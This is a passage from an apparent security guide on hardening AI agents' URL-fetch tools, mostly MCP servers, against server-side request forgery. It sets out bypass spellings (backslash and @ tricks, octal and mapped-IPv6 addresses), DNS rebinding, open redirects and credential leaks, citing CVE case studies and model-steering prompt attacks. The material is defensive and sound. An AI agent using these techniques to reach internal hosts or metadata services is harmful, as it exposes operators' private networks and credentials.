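The code checks the port because different ports on the same host can lead to different programs. An operator who allows the documentation site probably doesn't mean to allow an administration page on port 8080 of the same machine. `url.port` is empty when the URL uses the scheme's standard port, so `https://docs.example.org:443/` passes.

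To allow `example.org` and all its subdomains, the tool should accept a host that equals `example.org` or ends with `.example.org`. Without the leading dot, `badexample.org` would pass too, which is the same mistake as accepting `work_old` because it starts with `work`. In a regular expression, an unescaped full stop matches any character, so the pattern `docs.example.org` also matches `docs-example.org`, a domain that anyone could register.

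The operator should not allow every subdomain of a domain such as `github.io`, because anyone can create a site under it. The Public Suffix List records many such domains, but WHATWG's *URL*, the standard that browsers and Node follow, warns that the list differs between programs and cannot provide a hard security boundary.

Some allowlists also restrict the path, for example to `https://docs.example.org/guides/`. A tool that does this should compare whole path segments after parsing, because the parser resolves `..` and treats `%2e%2e` the same way. WHATWG recommends basing security decisions on the origin (scheme, host and port) instead.

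### URLs that resemble an allowed one

The table compares `checkUrl` with a common shortcut, which is to test whether the text begins with `https://docs.example.org`.

| URL from the model | Shortcut | Host that Node finds | `checkUrl` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `https://docs.example.org.attacker.example/` | **Accepted** | `docs.example.org.attacker.example` | Refused |
| `https://docs.example.org@attacker.example/` | **Accepted** | `attacker.example` | Refused |
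| `https://docs.example.org./install` | Accepted | `docs.example.org.` | Refused |
| `HTTPS://Docs.Example.ORG/install` | Refused | `docs.example.org` | Accepted |
| `https://docs.exаmple.org/install`, with a Cyrillic "а" | Refused | `docs.xn--exmple-4nf.org` | Refused |
| `https://docs.example.org\@attacker.example/` | Accepted | `docs.example.org` | Refused |
| `https://attacker.example\@docs.example.org/` | Refused | `attacker.example` | Refused |

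The bold entries let the tool contact the attacker's host. In the first URL, the allowed name is only a subdomain of `attacker.example`, because the most significant part of a domain name is on the right. In the second, everything before the `@` is a user name. A person approving the request could easily misread either URL, so an approval prompt should show the parsed host separately.

The trailing dot in the third URL marks a domain name as complete. `docs.example.org.` normally resolves to the same address as `docs.example.org`, but the parser keeps the dot and treats the two as different hosts. An allowlist that requires an exact match will harmlessly refuse the version with the dot. A denylist can let a blocked host through, because a rule against `localhost` does not match `localhost.` unless the tool removes the dot first.

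Host names are case-insensitive, and the parser converts them to lower case. It converts names with non-ASCII letters to an ASCII form that begins with `xn--`, so a Cyrillic lookalike of an allowed name no longer resembles it. To allow a host with accented letters, an operator should put its `xn--` form on the list.

`checkUrl` refuses the Cyrillic URL before parsing it, because its rules forbid non-ASCII characters. This also blocks harmless URLs, such as those with Japanese words in the path. The model can percent-encode those words and try again. A research tool that often fetches such pages can drop the non-ASCII rule and rely on checking the parsed host.

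### Why two parsers find different hosts

The last two URLs in the table are ambiguous because URLs have two main specifications. RFC 3986, an internet standard from 2005, defines a grammar in which a backslash is not a valid character, so a strict parser would reject both URLs. Many parsers instead split the string at the RFC's separator characters and treat a backslash as an ordinary character. In the last URL, such a parser takes `attacker.example\` as the user name and `docs.example.org` as the host.

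WHATWG wrote its standard to describe how browsers behave, and browsers accept much malformed input. In an `http` or `https` URL, they read a backslash as a slash. The host in the last URL therefore ends at the backslash, so a browser connects to `attacker.example`.

Both readings can occur in a single Python program. The standard library's `urlsplit` finds `docs.example.org` in that URL, while the `requests` library contacts `attacker.example`. A developer who checks the host with `urlsplit` and then passes the URL to `requests` has approved the wrong host. The sixth URL in the table would get past the check in the opposite case, where a program checks with a browser-style parser and fetches with one that treats the backslash as an ordinary character.

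The security researcher Orange Tsai drew attention to such mismatches in a 2017 conference talk, *A New Era of SSRF*. In one of his examples, three Python libraries were given the same string and sent requests to three different addresses. In 2022 researchers at the security companies Claroty and Snyk compared 16 URL parsers and found that they disagreed about schemes, slashes, backslashes and encoded characters. The researchers also reported eight vulnerabilities in software that depended on the parsers.

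Parsers can disagree even when they follow the same standard. In 2023, Safari's parser rejected a URL with a backslash after the host, while Chrome, Firefox and Node accepted it, as caruso reported in *URLParser should parse URLs including authority and a backslash after the host*. Apple's browser engine has since changed to match the others.

A browser-style parser silently repairs many other errors. It removes tabs and line breaks from anywhere in the URL, decodes percent-encoded letters in the host, and accepts `https:example.org` without slashes. Under the standard, each of these is a "validation error" that does not stop the parser. `new URL` can therefore succeed on malformed text, and searching the original text can miss a host that appears only after these repairs.

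Using one parser removes most of this risk. Rejecting URLs that contain backslashes or unusual characters also protects the tool when another component, such as a proxy or logging system, parses the URL again.

### One address in several spellings

A host allowlist that contains only names rejects every numeric address. A tool that accepts any public host has to recognise numeric addresses, which can take unexpected forms.

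An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number. The usual notation writes its four bytes in decimal, with the first byte counting for most. For the loopback address `127.0.0.1`, the number is:

127 × 2²⁴ + 0 × 2¹⁶ + 0 × 2⁸ + 1 = 2,130,706,432 + 1 = 2,130,706,433

Browser-style parsers accept that number as a host, along with several mixtures of notation:

| Host in the URL | How the parser reads it |
|---|---|
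| `127.0.0.1` | Four decimal bytes |
| `0x7f.0.0.1` | The first byte is hexadecimal: 7 × 16 + 15 = 127 |
| `0177.0.0.1` | The first byte is octal: 1 × 64 + 7 × 8 + 7 = 127 |
| `127.1` | The last number fills the remaining three bytes |
| `2130706433` | One number gives all four bytes |

All five become `127.0.0.1` in `url.hostname`. A parser that ignores the leading zero in `0177.0.0.1` would read it as `177.0.0.1`, a public address. The standard's parser also converts circled digits, so the host `①.②.③.④` becomes `1.2.3.4`. Until this summer, the standard did not count that as an error. It now includes a validation error for such hosts, proposed by van Kesteren (2026), but the parser still accepts them.

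Python's `urlsplit` leaves the host `2130706433` as text, and `ipaddress.ip_address("2130706433")` raises an error because the string is not in the usual notation. If the tool then treats the host as an ordinary name, the operating system's resolver may convert it to 127.0.0.1. The grammar in RFC 3986 allows only the four-part decimal form for an IPv4 address, but the RFC warns that many programs pass other forms to system functions that accept them.

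IPv6 addresses have 128 bits, which people write as eight groups of hexadecimal digits, with `::` in place of a run of zeros. In a URL they need square brackets. One range, `::ffff:0:0/96`, holds IPv4 addresses in IPv6 form, and the last 32 bits are the IPv4 address. A URL can write those bits in decimal, as in `[::ffff:127.0.0.1]`, but the parser combines them into two hexadecimal groups:

- 127 × 256 + 0 = 32,512, which is `7f00` in hexadecimal
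- 0 × 256 + 1 = 1, which is `1`

The host `[::ffff:127.0.0.1]` becomes `[::ffff:7f00:1]`, and `[::ffff:192.168.1.1]` becomes `[::ffff:c0a8:101]`. On most systems, a connection to an IPv4-mapped address like these goes to the IPv4 address it contains.

The simplest policy is to refuse numeric hosts, since a research assistant seldom has a good reason to fetch a page by IP address. The tool still needs a test for internal addresses, because it must check every address that a host name resolves to.

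### Address ranges to refuse

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) coordinates the allocation of internet addresses. Its *IPv4 Special-Purpose Address Space* (2009), last updated in October 2025, lists address ranges with special uses and whether each is globally reachable. Its *IPv6 Special-Purpose Address Registry* (2006) does the same for IPv6. The number after the slash in a range is how many leading bits its addresses share.

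| Refuse | Use |
|---|---|
| `0.0.0.0/8` | "This network"; on Linux, a connection to `0.0.0.0` reaches the local machine |
| `10.0.0.0/8`, `172.16.0.0/12`, `192.168.0.0/16` | Private networks |
| `100.64.0.0/10` | Addresses that customers share inside a provider's network |
| `127.0.0.0/8` | Loopback |
| `169.254.0.0/16` | Link-local, including cloud metadata services |
| `192.0.0.0/24` | Protocol assignments |
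| `192.0.2.0/24`, `198.51.100.0/24`, `203.0.113.0/24` | Documentation |
| `192.88.99.0/24` | Relays for 6to4, an old method of carrying IPv6 over IPv4 |
| `198.18.0.0/15` | Network benchmarks |
| `224.0.0.0/4` | Multicast |
| `240.0.0.0/4` | Reserved, including the broadcast address |
| All IPv6 outside `2000::/3` | Loopback (`::1`), private (`fc00::/7`), link-local (`fe80::/10`), multicast (`ff00::/8`) and others |
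| `2001::/23` | Protocol assignments, including Teredo, another way of carrying IPv6 over IPv4 |
| `2001:db8::/32`, `3fff::/20` | Documentation |
| `2002::/16` | 6to4 addresses, which contain an IPv4 address |

The special-purpose registry doesn't include multicast, so a developer who copies only that registry will leave out `224.0.0.0/4`. A few registry entries are globally reachable and don't need to be refused, such as `192.175.48.0/24`, whose servers answer misdirected DNS queries. Two single addresses inside `192.0.0.0/24` are also reachable, but a page-fetching tool loses nothing by refusing the whole block.

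For IPv6, the table works as an allowlist with a few exceptions, because IANA currently allocates ordinary public addresses only from `2000::/3`. This is safer than listing the internal ranges one by one. Before version 1.0.32, the guard in MCPHub, a program for managing many MCP servers, covered loopback, private and mapped IPv6 addresses but omitted three other ranges that can contain an IPv4 address. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-79749*, these were 6to4, Teredo and `64:ff9b::/96`, which networks use for NAT64 translation.

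NAT64 needs an exception on some networks. Where machines have only IPv6, the network's DNS server may return a `64:ff9b::` address for every site that has only IPv4. A tool on such a network should take the IPv4 address from the last 32 bits and test that, as the code below does for mapped addresses:

```python
from ipaddress import ip_address, ip_network

REFUSED = [ip_network(block) for block in IPV4_BLOCKS + IPV6_BLOCKS]
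PUBLIC_IPV6 = ip_network("2000::/3")

def is_public(text: str) -> bool:
    address = ip_address(text)
    if address.version == 6 and address.ipv4_mapped is not None:
        address = address.ipv4_mapped
    if address.version == 6 and address not in PUBLIC_IPV6:
        return False
    return not any(address in block for block in REFUSED)
```

`IPV4_BLOCKS` and `IPV6_BLOCKS` contain the ranges in the table. `ip_address` converts the text to a number, and all later comparisons use numbers, so the address's spelling no longer matters. If the conversion fails, the function raises an error, which the caller must treat as a refusal. Node's `net.BlockList` also compares addresses as numbers and matches mapped addresses against IPv4 rules.

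Python's `is_global` property returns `True` for IPv4 multicast addresses, and its results for some ranges have changed between versions. An explicit list of address ranges takes a few more lines but gives the same results in every version.

### Three guards that tested text

The Markdownify MCP server converts web pages and other documents to Markdown. The original code checked only that the model had supplied a URL, so the server would fetch internal pages and return them (CVE-2025-5276). *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the repair, which parsed the URL, required `http` or `https`, and passed the host to the function `is_ip_private`.

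*markdownify mcp Report* explains that the function recognised only numeric addresses, so `127.0.0.1` failed the test but the name `localhost` passed. The report also found that the server followed redirects without checking them. Another weakness is that the code checked the parsed URL but passed the original string to the conversion function, so a component with a different parser could have contacted a different host.

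The bypass received its own number, CVE-2025-65512, in December 2025. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* (2025) lists no fixed version for it. GCVE (2025) now lists only versions before 1.0.0 as affected by the original flaw, but that does not show that 1.0.0 also stops the bypass.

Shi and colleagues conclude from cases like this that code fixes tend to be incomplete, and propose adding security instructions to the tool descriptions that the model reads. In their tests, only about one of 792 malicious prompts succeeded (0.13%). The instructions may well make attacks rarer, but they cannot replace the check, because they have no effect on a request that reaches the server without going through a model. Markdownify's fix failed because it tested the wrong thing, and ordinary code can do the correct check.

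**auth-fetch-mcp** opens pages in a browser so that an AI application can read sites where the user is logged in. Its check included a case for mapped IPv6 addresses, which removed `::ffff:` from the front of the host and used Node to test whether the rest was an IPv4 address. But the parser had already changed `[::ffff:127.0.0.1]` to `[::ffff:7f00:1]`. Because `7f00:1` is not an IPv4 address, the check let the URL through (CVE-2026-49857).

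The developer's check looked for the spelling a person would type, but the function received only the parser's spelling. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55211 · Npm · Auth-Fetch-Mcp* (2026) describes a test of version 3.0.1 in which the server refused `127.0.0.1` and `[::1]` but returned a secret page through the mapped form. The user had to click a "Capture" button first. The proposed repair converts the two hexadecimal groups back to four decimal bytes before checking them. This stops the bypass, but checking the address as a number would make the conversion unnecessary.

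Public databases differ on which release contains the fix. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026) lists 3.0.2, while the description in NVD's *CVE-2026-49857 Detail* (2026) lists 3.0.1. OSV's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026) gives 3.0.1 in its description and 3.0.2 in a data field. The test result makes it unlikely that 3.0.1 fixes the flaw.

The confusion may come from an earlier flaw in the same server, which GitLab's *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026) describes as a lack of any URL validation. Version 3.0.1 contains the missing check. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-44918 · Npm · Auth-Fetch-Mcp* suggested blocking eight address ranges, which did not include mapped addresses. Operators should confirm the fixed version in the maintainer's own advisory and not rely on 3.0.1 until then.

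**mcp-fetch.** Here the problem was the square brackets. VulnCheck's *mcp-fetch through 1.6.3 Server-Side Request Forgery via Unstripped IPv6 Literal Brackets* traces what happened to `http://[::1]/` (CVE-2026-80347):

1. The parser returned the host as `[::1]`, with its brackets.
2. The guard called `net.isIP`, which does not recognise an address in brackets and returned zero.
3. The guard therefore skipped its tests for private addresses and looked the host up as a name.
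4. The lookup found no addresses, so none of them was private, and the guard reported the URL as safe.
5. The HTTP client removed the brackets and connected to the local machine.

Removing the brackets would not have been enough, because the guard also didn't check for IPv4-mapped IPv6 addresses. An attacker could use one to reach any internal IPv4 address, including that of a cloud metadata service. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-80347* (2026) lists no fixed release. According to GitLab, another MCP server, open-webSearch, had the same two faults.

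The fourth step is worth looking for in other code because a guard that refuses a URL only when it finds a private address will accept the URL if the lookup returns no addresses. The tool should require at least one address and refuse the URL unless every address is public.

### What the string cannot tell you

These spellings matter only when an attacker puts an internal address in the URL itself. A domain's owner can instead point an ordinary-looking host name at 127.0.0.1 in DNS, and parsing the URL won't reveal this. After a URL parses successfully, a tool that accepts any public host should look up the name and check the resulting address before connecting.

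## Checking the address at connection time and at every redirect

A research assistant's `fetch_url`, which has to accept any public host, might handle a URL like this:

```python
url = check_url(text)                  # the parsing checks
for address in look_up_all(url.host):  # IPv4 and IPv6
    if not is_public(address):
        raise UrlRefused("address not allowed")
response = http_client.get(url)
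```

The last line makes the check ineffective, because the HTTP client looks up the name again and the domain's owner can return a different address the second time.

### Two lookups, two answers

Every DNS answer includes a lifetime, which is how many seconds a resolver may reuse that answer. Ordinary sites set the lifetime to minutes or hours, so two lookups in quick succession normally return the same cached answer. An attacker can set it to zero so that each lookup goes back to the attacker's DNS server, which can give a different answer every time.

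WeKnora, Tencent's framework for searching and analysing documents with language models, had this flaw in its `web_fetch` tool (CVE-2026-30858). GitHub's *GHSA-H6GW-8F77-MMMP* (2026) describes a demonstration that went as follows:

| Step | What happens | DNS answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | WeKnora's `validateParams` function looks up the attacker's host name | 1.1.1.1, lifetime zero |
| 2 | The address is public, so the URL passes | |
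| 3 | The tool gives the unchanged URL to a headless browser, one that runs without a window | |
| 4 | The browser looks up the name again | 127.0.0.1 |
| 5 | The browser connects to WeKnora's own machine, and the tool returns the page it finds there | |

The advisory warns that the attack may take several attempts. The attacker's DNS server gave the public address only in its first response. If the check caused two queries, perhaps one for IPv4 and one for IPv6, the second would return the internal address and the tool would refuse the URL. An agent that retries after an error gives the attacker more chances.

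Tencent fixed the flaw in version 0.3.0. GitHub rates it as high severity, while MITRE's *CVE-2026-30858* (2026) gives it 6.5 out of 10. The ratings differ mainly because GitHub and MITRE disagree about whether the attacker needs an account.

ContextForge, a gateway that sits in front of other MCP servers, had the same gap in a function for testing a server's address. The developers knew about it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3684* (2026) quotes two source code comments in which they describe DNS rebinding and suggest pinning the address as the remedy. ContextForge had settings for blocking networks and for refusing a URL when a lookup fails, but these applied only to the first lookup. An operator could easily have thought they covered the connection too. Exploiting the flaw required an administrative interface that is off by default and an account with a particular permission. Version 1.0.3 fixes the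 flaw.

"DNS rebinding" also refers to an attack on an MCP server running on a user's machine. When the user visits the attacker's web page, the attacker changes the address that the page's host name resolves to, so that the page's scripts can reach the server. To prevent this, the server must refuse requests with an unexpected `Host` or `Origin` header.

### Connecting to the address that passed the check

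Address pinning removes the second lookup by making the client connect to exactly the address that the tool checked. The obvious way to do this is to replace the host name in the URL with the address, but the server still needs the name for two purposes:

- **The TLS certificate.** An HTTPS server proves its identity with a certificate for `docs.example.org`, not for its IP address. The client has to ask for that name when it sets up the encrypted connection and compare the certificate with it.
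- **The `Host` header.** Many sites can share one address, and the server uses this header to choose between them.

The safe-download code in Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, puts the checked IP address in the URL and supplies the original hostname separately for the certificate check and the Host header. It leaves the port number out of the header, which could cause problems on a server that uses a non-standard port. Developers who get certificate errors after pinning the address sometimes turn off certificate checking, which would let anyone on the network path impersonate the site.

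In Node, the tool can leave the URL alone and replace the client's lookup function:

```js
import https from "node:https";
import { lookup } from "node:dns/promises";

async function getPinned(url) {
  const found = await lookup(url.hostname, { all: true });
  if (!found.length || !found.every((a) => isPublic(a.address))) {
    throw new Error("address not allowed");
  }
  const pinned = (host, options, done) => options.all
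    ? done(null, found)
    : done(null, found[0].address, found[0].family);
  return new Promise((resolve, reject) => {
    https.get(url, { lookup: pinned, agent: false }, resolve)
      .on("error", reject);
  });
}
```

`isPublic` is a Node version of `is_public`. The client calls the lookup function, `pinned`, which returns the addresses that have already passed the check. Because the URL still contains the host name, Node fills in the `Host` header and checks the certificate as usual. Node doesn't call the lookup function when the URL contains a numeric address, so the code checks addresses before the request and not inside `pinned`.

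Requiring HTTPS limits what rebinding can achieve. If `attacker.example` starts resolving to `10.0.0.7`, the machine there must present a valid certificate for `attacker.example` before the client sends its request, and an internal server almost never has one. The demonstrations against WeKnora and ContextForge both used plain `http`. The address check is still necessary because the tool would otherwise connect to the internal machine, and the difference between a refused connection and a failed certificate check can reveal which services are running.

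### Checking inside the connection step

The other repair lets the client do its own lookup and checks the resulting address just before the client connects. In Go, a program can do this by giving the HTTP client a `Control` function. If the function returns an error, the client abandons the connection. *Preventing Server Side Request Forgery in Golang* (agwa.name, 2019) contains an example that permits only TCP connections to ports 80 and 443 on public addresses.

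This is the network equivalent of checking a file that is already open. The function receives the numeric address the client is about to use, so the spelling of the host no longer matters and a later DNS lookup can't change the address. It also runs for every new connection, including those the client opens after a redirect or when the first address fails. As long as every request uses this client, a developer can't forget to call the function for a particular request.

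But the function receives only an address and a port, so it can't check whether the host is on the allowlist or whether the client is about to send a password there. A tool with a host allowlist still has to check the URL at every redirect.

Where the HTTP library has a suitable hook, I would expect fewer mistakes with this method than with pinning, since it leaves TLS alone.

 Pinning is the fallback for libraries without one.

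### Several addresses, old connections and proxies

A host name can have several addresses, and an HTTP client will usually try another if one doesn't answer. Many clients start an IPv6 and an IPv4 connection almost at the same time and keep whichever succeeds first. An attacker can exploit this without rebinding by publishing one public address where nothing answers and one internal address. A tool that checks only the first address, or only the IPv4 ones, will approve the name, and the client will fall back to the internal address.

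The tool should therefore refuse the name if any of its addresses is internal. Pydantic does this, then connects to the first address. If that address is down, or if it is IPv6 and the machine has no IPv6 connection, the download fails even though another address would have worked. A Rust fetch tool whose source is on Docs.rs instead returns every address that passed, so the caller can pin the whole list. It also returns an empty list when an operator has turned the guard off, so the calling code must not treat an empty list as a failed lookup.

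HTTP clients also keep connections open and reuse them for later requests. Rebinding can't redirect a reused connection, because it still leads to the address it had when it opened, but other code with a looser policy may have opened it. In the Node example, `agent: false` forces a new connection for each request, because a shared pool could supply an existing connection without calling `pinned`. If the tool pins the address by putting it in the URL, a client that identifies connections by the URL's host could reuse one site's connection for a second site at the same address, after checking only the first site's certificate. Opening a new connection for each fetch takes a fraction of a second, which hardly matters to an agent.

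A proxy can defeat the address check by looking up the destination's hostname itself. Many HTTP libraries read a proxy's address from environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, often without the developer noticing. A `Control` function then receives only the proxy's address. The Go example on agwa.name leaves environment proxies switched on. A fetch tool should turn off environment proxies unless the operator has chosen a proxy to do the checking.

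In FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, the function that fetches login-related documents normally looks up the host name, checks the addresses and connects only to an address it has checked. An operator can set `FASTMCP_SSRF_TRUST_PROXY` to skip the lookup and send all of the function's requests through a proxy. If no proxy is configured, the function fetches nothing, so a missing setting can't leave the tool unprotected. FastMCP warns that it doesn't verify what the proxy blocks.

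### When an allowlist helps against rebinding

When `fetch_url` accepts only `docs.example.org`, an attacker must control the DNS records of `example.org` to use rebinding, and could then probably change the documentation too.

The protection is weaker in several situations:

- The allowlist includes every subdomain, and customers or other teams can create some of them.
- A listed name still points to a cloud service that the company has stopped using, and somebody else can claim it there.
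- The company's internal DNS server gives a different answer from the public one, so a listed name leads to an internal machine without any attack.
- A listed host redirects to a host that isn't on the list.

HTTPS may not help with the first and third of these, because companies often use one certificate for all their subdomains, and an internal server may have that certificate too.

Some allowed hosts are internal on purpose, such as a company wiki at `10.0.0.20`. The operator should permit that address for that host name only. Turning off the address check for the whole tool would let any other URL reach the internal network.

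### Three ways to handle a redirect

A check on the first URL doesn't cover redirects. VulDB's *dmitryglhf mcp-url-downloader 0.1.0 Server-Side Request Forgery* describes an MCP server that looked up the original host and refused internal addresses, but then sent its requests with `follow_redirects=True`. An attacker needed only a public web server that redirected to an internal one.

| Policy | What it breaks | What still needs care |
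|---|---|---|
| Refuse every redirect | Pages that have moved, shortened links, sites that add a slash or `www`, many file downloads | Very little |
| Return the new URL to the agent, which can request it in a new call | Sites that set a cookie during the redirect; each hop also costs another model call | The model can keep following a loop unless something limits the number of calls |
| Follow redirects in the tool's own code, repeating every check | Little, apart from very long chains | The loop has to repeat the checks correctly |

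Refusing redirects suits a tool with a fixed table of URLs, because the operator can put the final URLs in the table. FastMCP also refuses redirects, which is reasonable for machine-readable documents at known locations.

Returning the redirect URL to the model works well where a person approves each call, because the approval prompt shows the new host. It also suits an AI application with its own rules about which URLs the model may fetch, because the application applies them to the new request. The extra calls are more noticeable for a research assistant that opens dozens of pages.

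For most general fetch tools, following redirects in the tool's own code is the best compromise. UTCP, another protocol for calling tools, adopted this approach after its client had validated only the first URL and let the HTTP library follow the redirects. SecureLayer7 (2026) reports that version 1.1.4 turns off automatic redirects, validates each new URL, and stops after five hops. It also drops the request body after a 303 response, which tells the client to fetch the next page with an ordinary GET. Responses 307 and 308 tell the client to repeat the request with its body, so a tool that uploads data should refuse those when they lead to another host.

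A tool should not find the final URL with a preliminary HEAD request, check that URL, and then fetch the original one, because the server can redirect the two requests to different places.

### Open redirects and Google's MCP Toolbox

An open redirect is a page that sends visitors to whatever URL its own parameters contain. Sites use them for login pages and for counting clicks. Suppose `docs.example.org` has one:

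```text
https://docs.example.org/go?to=https://attacker.example/
```

`checkUrl` accepts this URL because the host is on the allowlist. If the client follows redirects automatically, the model can contact any host on the internet, and possibly internal ones. The operator of the fetch tool usually can't fix the site, so the tool has to apply the allowlist again after the redirect.

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases had this weakness in its general-purpose HTTP tools. The Toolbox cleaned user-supplied parameters, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), its HTTP client had no redirect policy and didn't check the target address. A crafted path could trigger an open redirect on the target server, and the Toolbox would follow it to an internal or external host. IONIX explains that a database record could supply the path, so the attacker didn't need to contact the Toolbox directly.

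The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and has a severity of 8.0 out of 10. Version 1.5.0, released on 18 June 2026, added `SSRFGuard`, which checks addresses at startup and protects against rebinding. Operators can also permit private networks in general or list particular address ranges. According to Stanciuc, Google credited Mohiuddin for reporting the flaw.

A startup check catches configuration mistakes early, but protecting against rebinding requires checking the address at connection time. An operator who uses the Toolbox with an internal service should allow that service's address range rather than all private networks. An address guard can't identify an attacker's public server as a bad destination, so if a path may contain private data, the operator should test whether the installed version follows redirects to other public hosts.

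### Credentials sent to a new host

If `fetch_url` logs in to the documentation site with a token, a redirect can send that token to another server. Many HTTP libraries remove the standard `Authorization` header when a redirect changes the host, but keep custom headers such as `X-API-Key`. If a developer writes a redirect loop that reuses the same headers for each request, the `Authorization` header also goes to the new host.

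This can also happen without a redirect. Another tool in Google's Toolbox fetched further pages of results from a healthcare database using a `pageURL` parameter that it didn't validate. OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* describes how the code that sent requests attached a login token to every request, whatever its destination. An attacker could supply the URL directly or place it where the tool expected a link to the next page.

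A tool that ties each credential to its intended destinations should therefore check the scheme, host and port again at every hop.

### A safe fetch loop

The following pseudocode combines the checks. It sends only GET requests:

```python
MAX_REDIRECTS = 5

def safe_fetch(text):
    deadline = now() + 20                    # seconds, for the whole chain
    url = check_url(text)

    for _ in range(MAX_REDIRECTS + 1):
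        addresses = look_up_all(url.host, deadline)
        if not addresses or not all(is_public(a) for a in addresses):
            raise UrlRefused("address not allowed")

        response = http_get(
            url,
            connect_to=addresses,            # no second lookup
            tls_name=url.host,               # the certificate must match
            headers={"Host": url.host, **credentials_for(url.origin)},
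            use_proxy=False,
            reuse_connection=False,
            follow_redirects=False,
            deadline=deadline,
        )

        if response.status not in (301, 302, 303, 307, 308):
            return response.read(max_bytes=5_000_000, deadline=deadline)

        location = response.headers.get("Location")
        response.close()
        if location is None:
            raise UrlRefused("redirect without a destination")
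        url = check_url(location, base=url)

    raise UrlRefused("too many redirects")
```

`check_url` applies the character rules to the redirect target, resolves it against the current URL, and repeats the checks on the scheme, user name, port and host. The base URL must contain the host name. If the tool used a pinned URL as the base, a relative redirect such as `/install/` would resolve to a URL without the host name, and the next certificate check would fail.

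The deadline covers the whole redirect chain, so a server can't stall the tool by answering each request slowly. The size limit should count decompressed bytes, because a small compressed reply can expand enormously.

Suppose the research assistant requests `https://docs.example.org/install`, and the site has moved that page to another host:

| | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the URL | The model | `Location: //cdn.example.net/install.html` |
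| Parsed URL | `https://docs.example.org/install` | `https://cdn.example.net/install.html` |
| `check_url` | Passes | Passes, because this tool accepts any public host |
| Lookup | One IPv6 and one IPv4 address, both public | One public IPv4 address |
| Connection | IPv6 fails, so the client tries the IPv4 address from the same list | Goes to the checked address |
| Certificate | Must match `docs.example.org` | Must match `cdn.example.net` |
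| Credentials | The documentation site's token | None |
| Response | 302, with the new location | 200, and the tool returns the page |

The documentation agent, whose allowlist has only one host, would stop at the second `check_url`. If `cdn.example.net` resolved to `10.0.0.7`, the research assistant would stop at the second lookup and send nothing to that address. If the DNS server changed its answer just after that lookup, the change would have no effect, because the client doesn't look up the name again.

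As with file paths, the tool should return the same short message to the model whether it refuses an address or the connection fails. Otherwise, the model can use the different errors to map the internal network. The log can record the address and the reason.

Pydantic's loop, which has the same structure and a limit of ten redirects, is a useful starting point. The company added protection to its URL downloads after a flaw in February 2026 that let a malicious message history make the server fetch internal addresses, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25580* (2026). The loop also depends on a correct `is_public`, and Pydantic's list of refused addresses has needed repairs since then. OSV's *CVE-2026-48782* (2026) describes a bypass that hid a cloud metadata address inside unusual forms of IPv6 address.

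### What the published rules require

Syed's Internet-Draft of June 2026 comes closest to these checks. Syed, who reported the Toolbox flaw, is its only author, and the draft is a work in progress due to expire on 3 December.

The MCP project's *Security Best Practices* has a section on SSRF. It covers MCP clients that log in to a remote server and fetch URLs the server supplied, as ToolHive did, but most of its advice applies equally well to a fetch tool.

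OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security advice, listed SSRF among the ten main risks to web applications in 2021. Its *A10 2021 Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2021) recommends defences in both the application and the network, and Cornucopia's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* reprints the application rules.

| | Syed | Model Context Protocol | OWASP, as reprinted by Cornucopia |
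|---|---|---|---|
| Rebinding | Must check the address at connection time | Consider pinning the DNS result | Be aware of rebinding and check-to-use races |
| Redirects | Should not follow by default; must check the address at each hop | Should validate each target; consider turning off automatic redirects | Turn them off |
| Destinations | Should block internal ranges | Should require HTTPS and block internal ranges | Use an allowlist of schemes, ports and destinations, not a denylist |

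The safe fetch loop follows redirects by default, which the draft advises against but permits if the tool checks each address. The draft requires only this address check after a redirect, but the loop also repeats the allowlist check and selects the credentials again. Without those two steps, an open redirect could still send private data to an outside host.

The MCP guidance's advice to "consider pinning" is too weak for a tool that accepts any public host, because an attacker needs only a cheap domain to exploit the gap. The guidance also lists fewer address ranges than a tool should refuse. It omits `100.64.0.0/10`, which contains Alibaba Cloud's metadata service, according to a comment in Pydantic's code. It also omits `0.0.0.0/8`, although the DNS server in the WeKnora demonstration was set up to return `0.0.0.0`. The guidance is right to warn developers against writing their own address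 parser.

OWASP's advice is harder to apply to a research assistant, which has no fixed list of destinations. OWASP also says that an application shouldn't send raw responses to its clients, but a fetch tool is meant to return the response. The advice fits the documentation agent much better. OWASP's longer *Server-Side Request Forgery Prevention Cheat Sheet* treats applications with known destinations as a separate case, for which it recommends an allowlist with redirects turned off.

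### Tools that drive a browser

Many pages show nothing useful until their scripts have run, so some tools load them in a real browser. The safe fetch loop can't protect such a tool. WeKnora's browser made its own DNS lookup, and loading a page can trigger many more as scripts request data, frames load other pages, and images and stylesheets come from other hosts. A page can also redirect the browser from inside its HTML, without an HTTP redirect.

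Browsers normally prevent a script from reading another site's replies, but they let it send many kinds of request. An internal service may act on a request even if the script can't read the reply. DNS rebinding also weakens the reading restriction, because the internal server then appears under the attacker's host name. If the tool returns a screenshot, the model may receive the contents of a frame that the page's script could not read.

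If a browser tool uses someone's everyday profile, an attacker can also reach their logged-in accounts. Syed refers to a public report of this problem in Microsoft's MCP server for Playwright, a library for controlling browsers. The tool should start each task with an empty profile unless the task needs a login.

Playwright can pass requests to a function in the tool before the browser sends them, so that the tool can refuse hosts that aren't on the allowlist. This check is worth doing, but it has gaps. The function receives a URL, not the address the browser will connect to. When a server redirects a request, Playwright calls the function only for the first URL. Service workers, which are scripts that a site can leave running in the background, can also make requests that bypass the function, so the tool should block these workers.

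For one or two fixed hosts, the operator can start Chrome with `--host-resolver-rules`, which maps each name to a chosen address. This pins the address for every request to those hosts, but the operator has to update the mapping when a site moves. A tool that only needs a page's text should try `safe_fetch` first and open the browser only if the result is unusable. When it opens the browser, the reliable place to check addresses is a proxy that does the DNS lookups itself, with a firewall that blocks every other route out.

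## Limits outside the tool's own code

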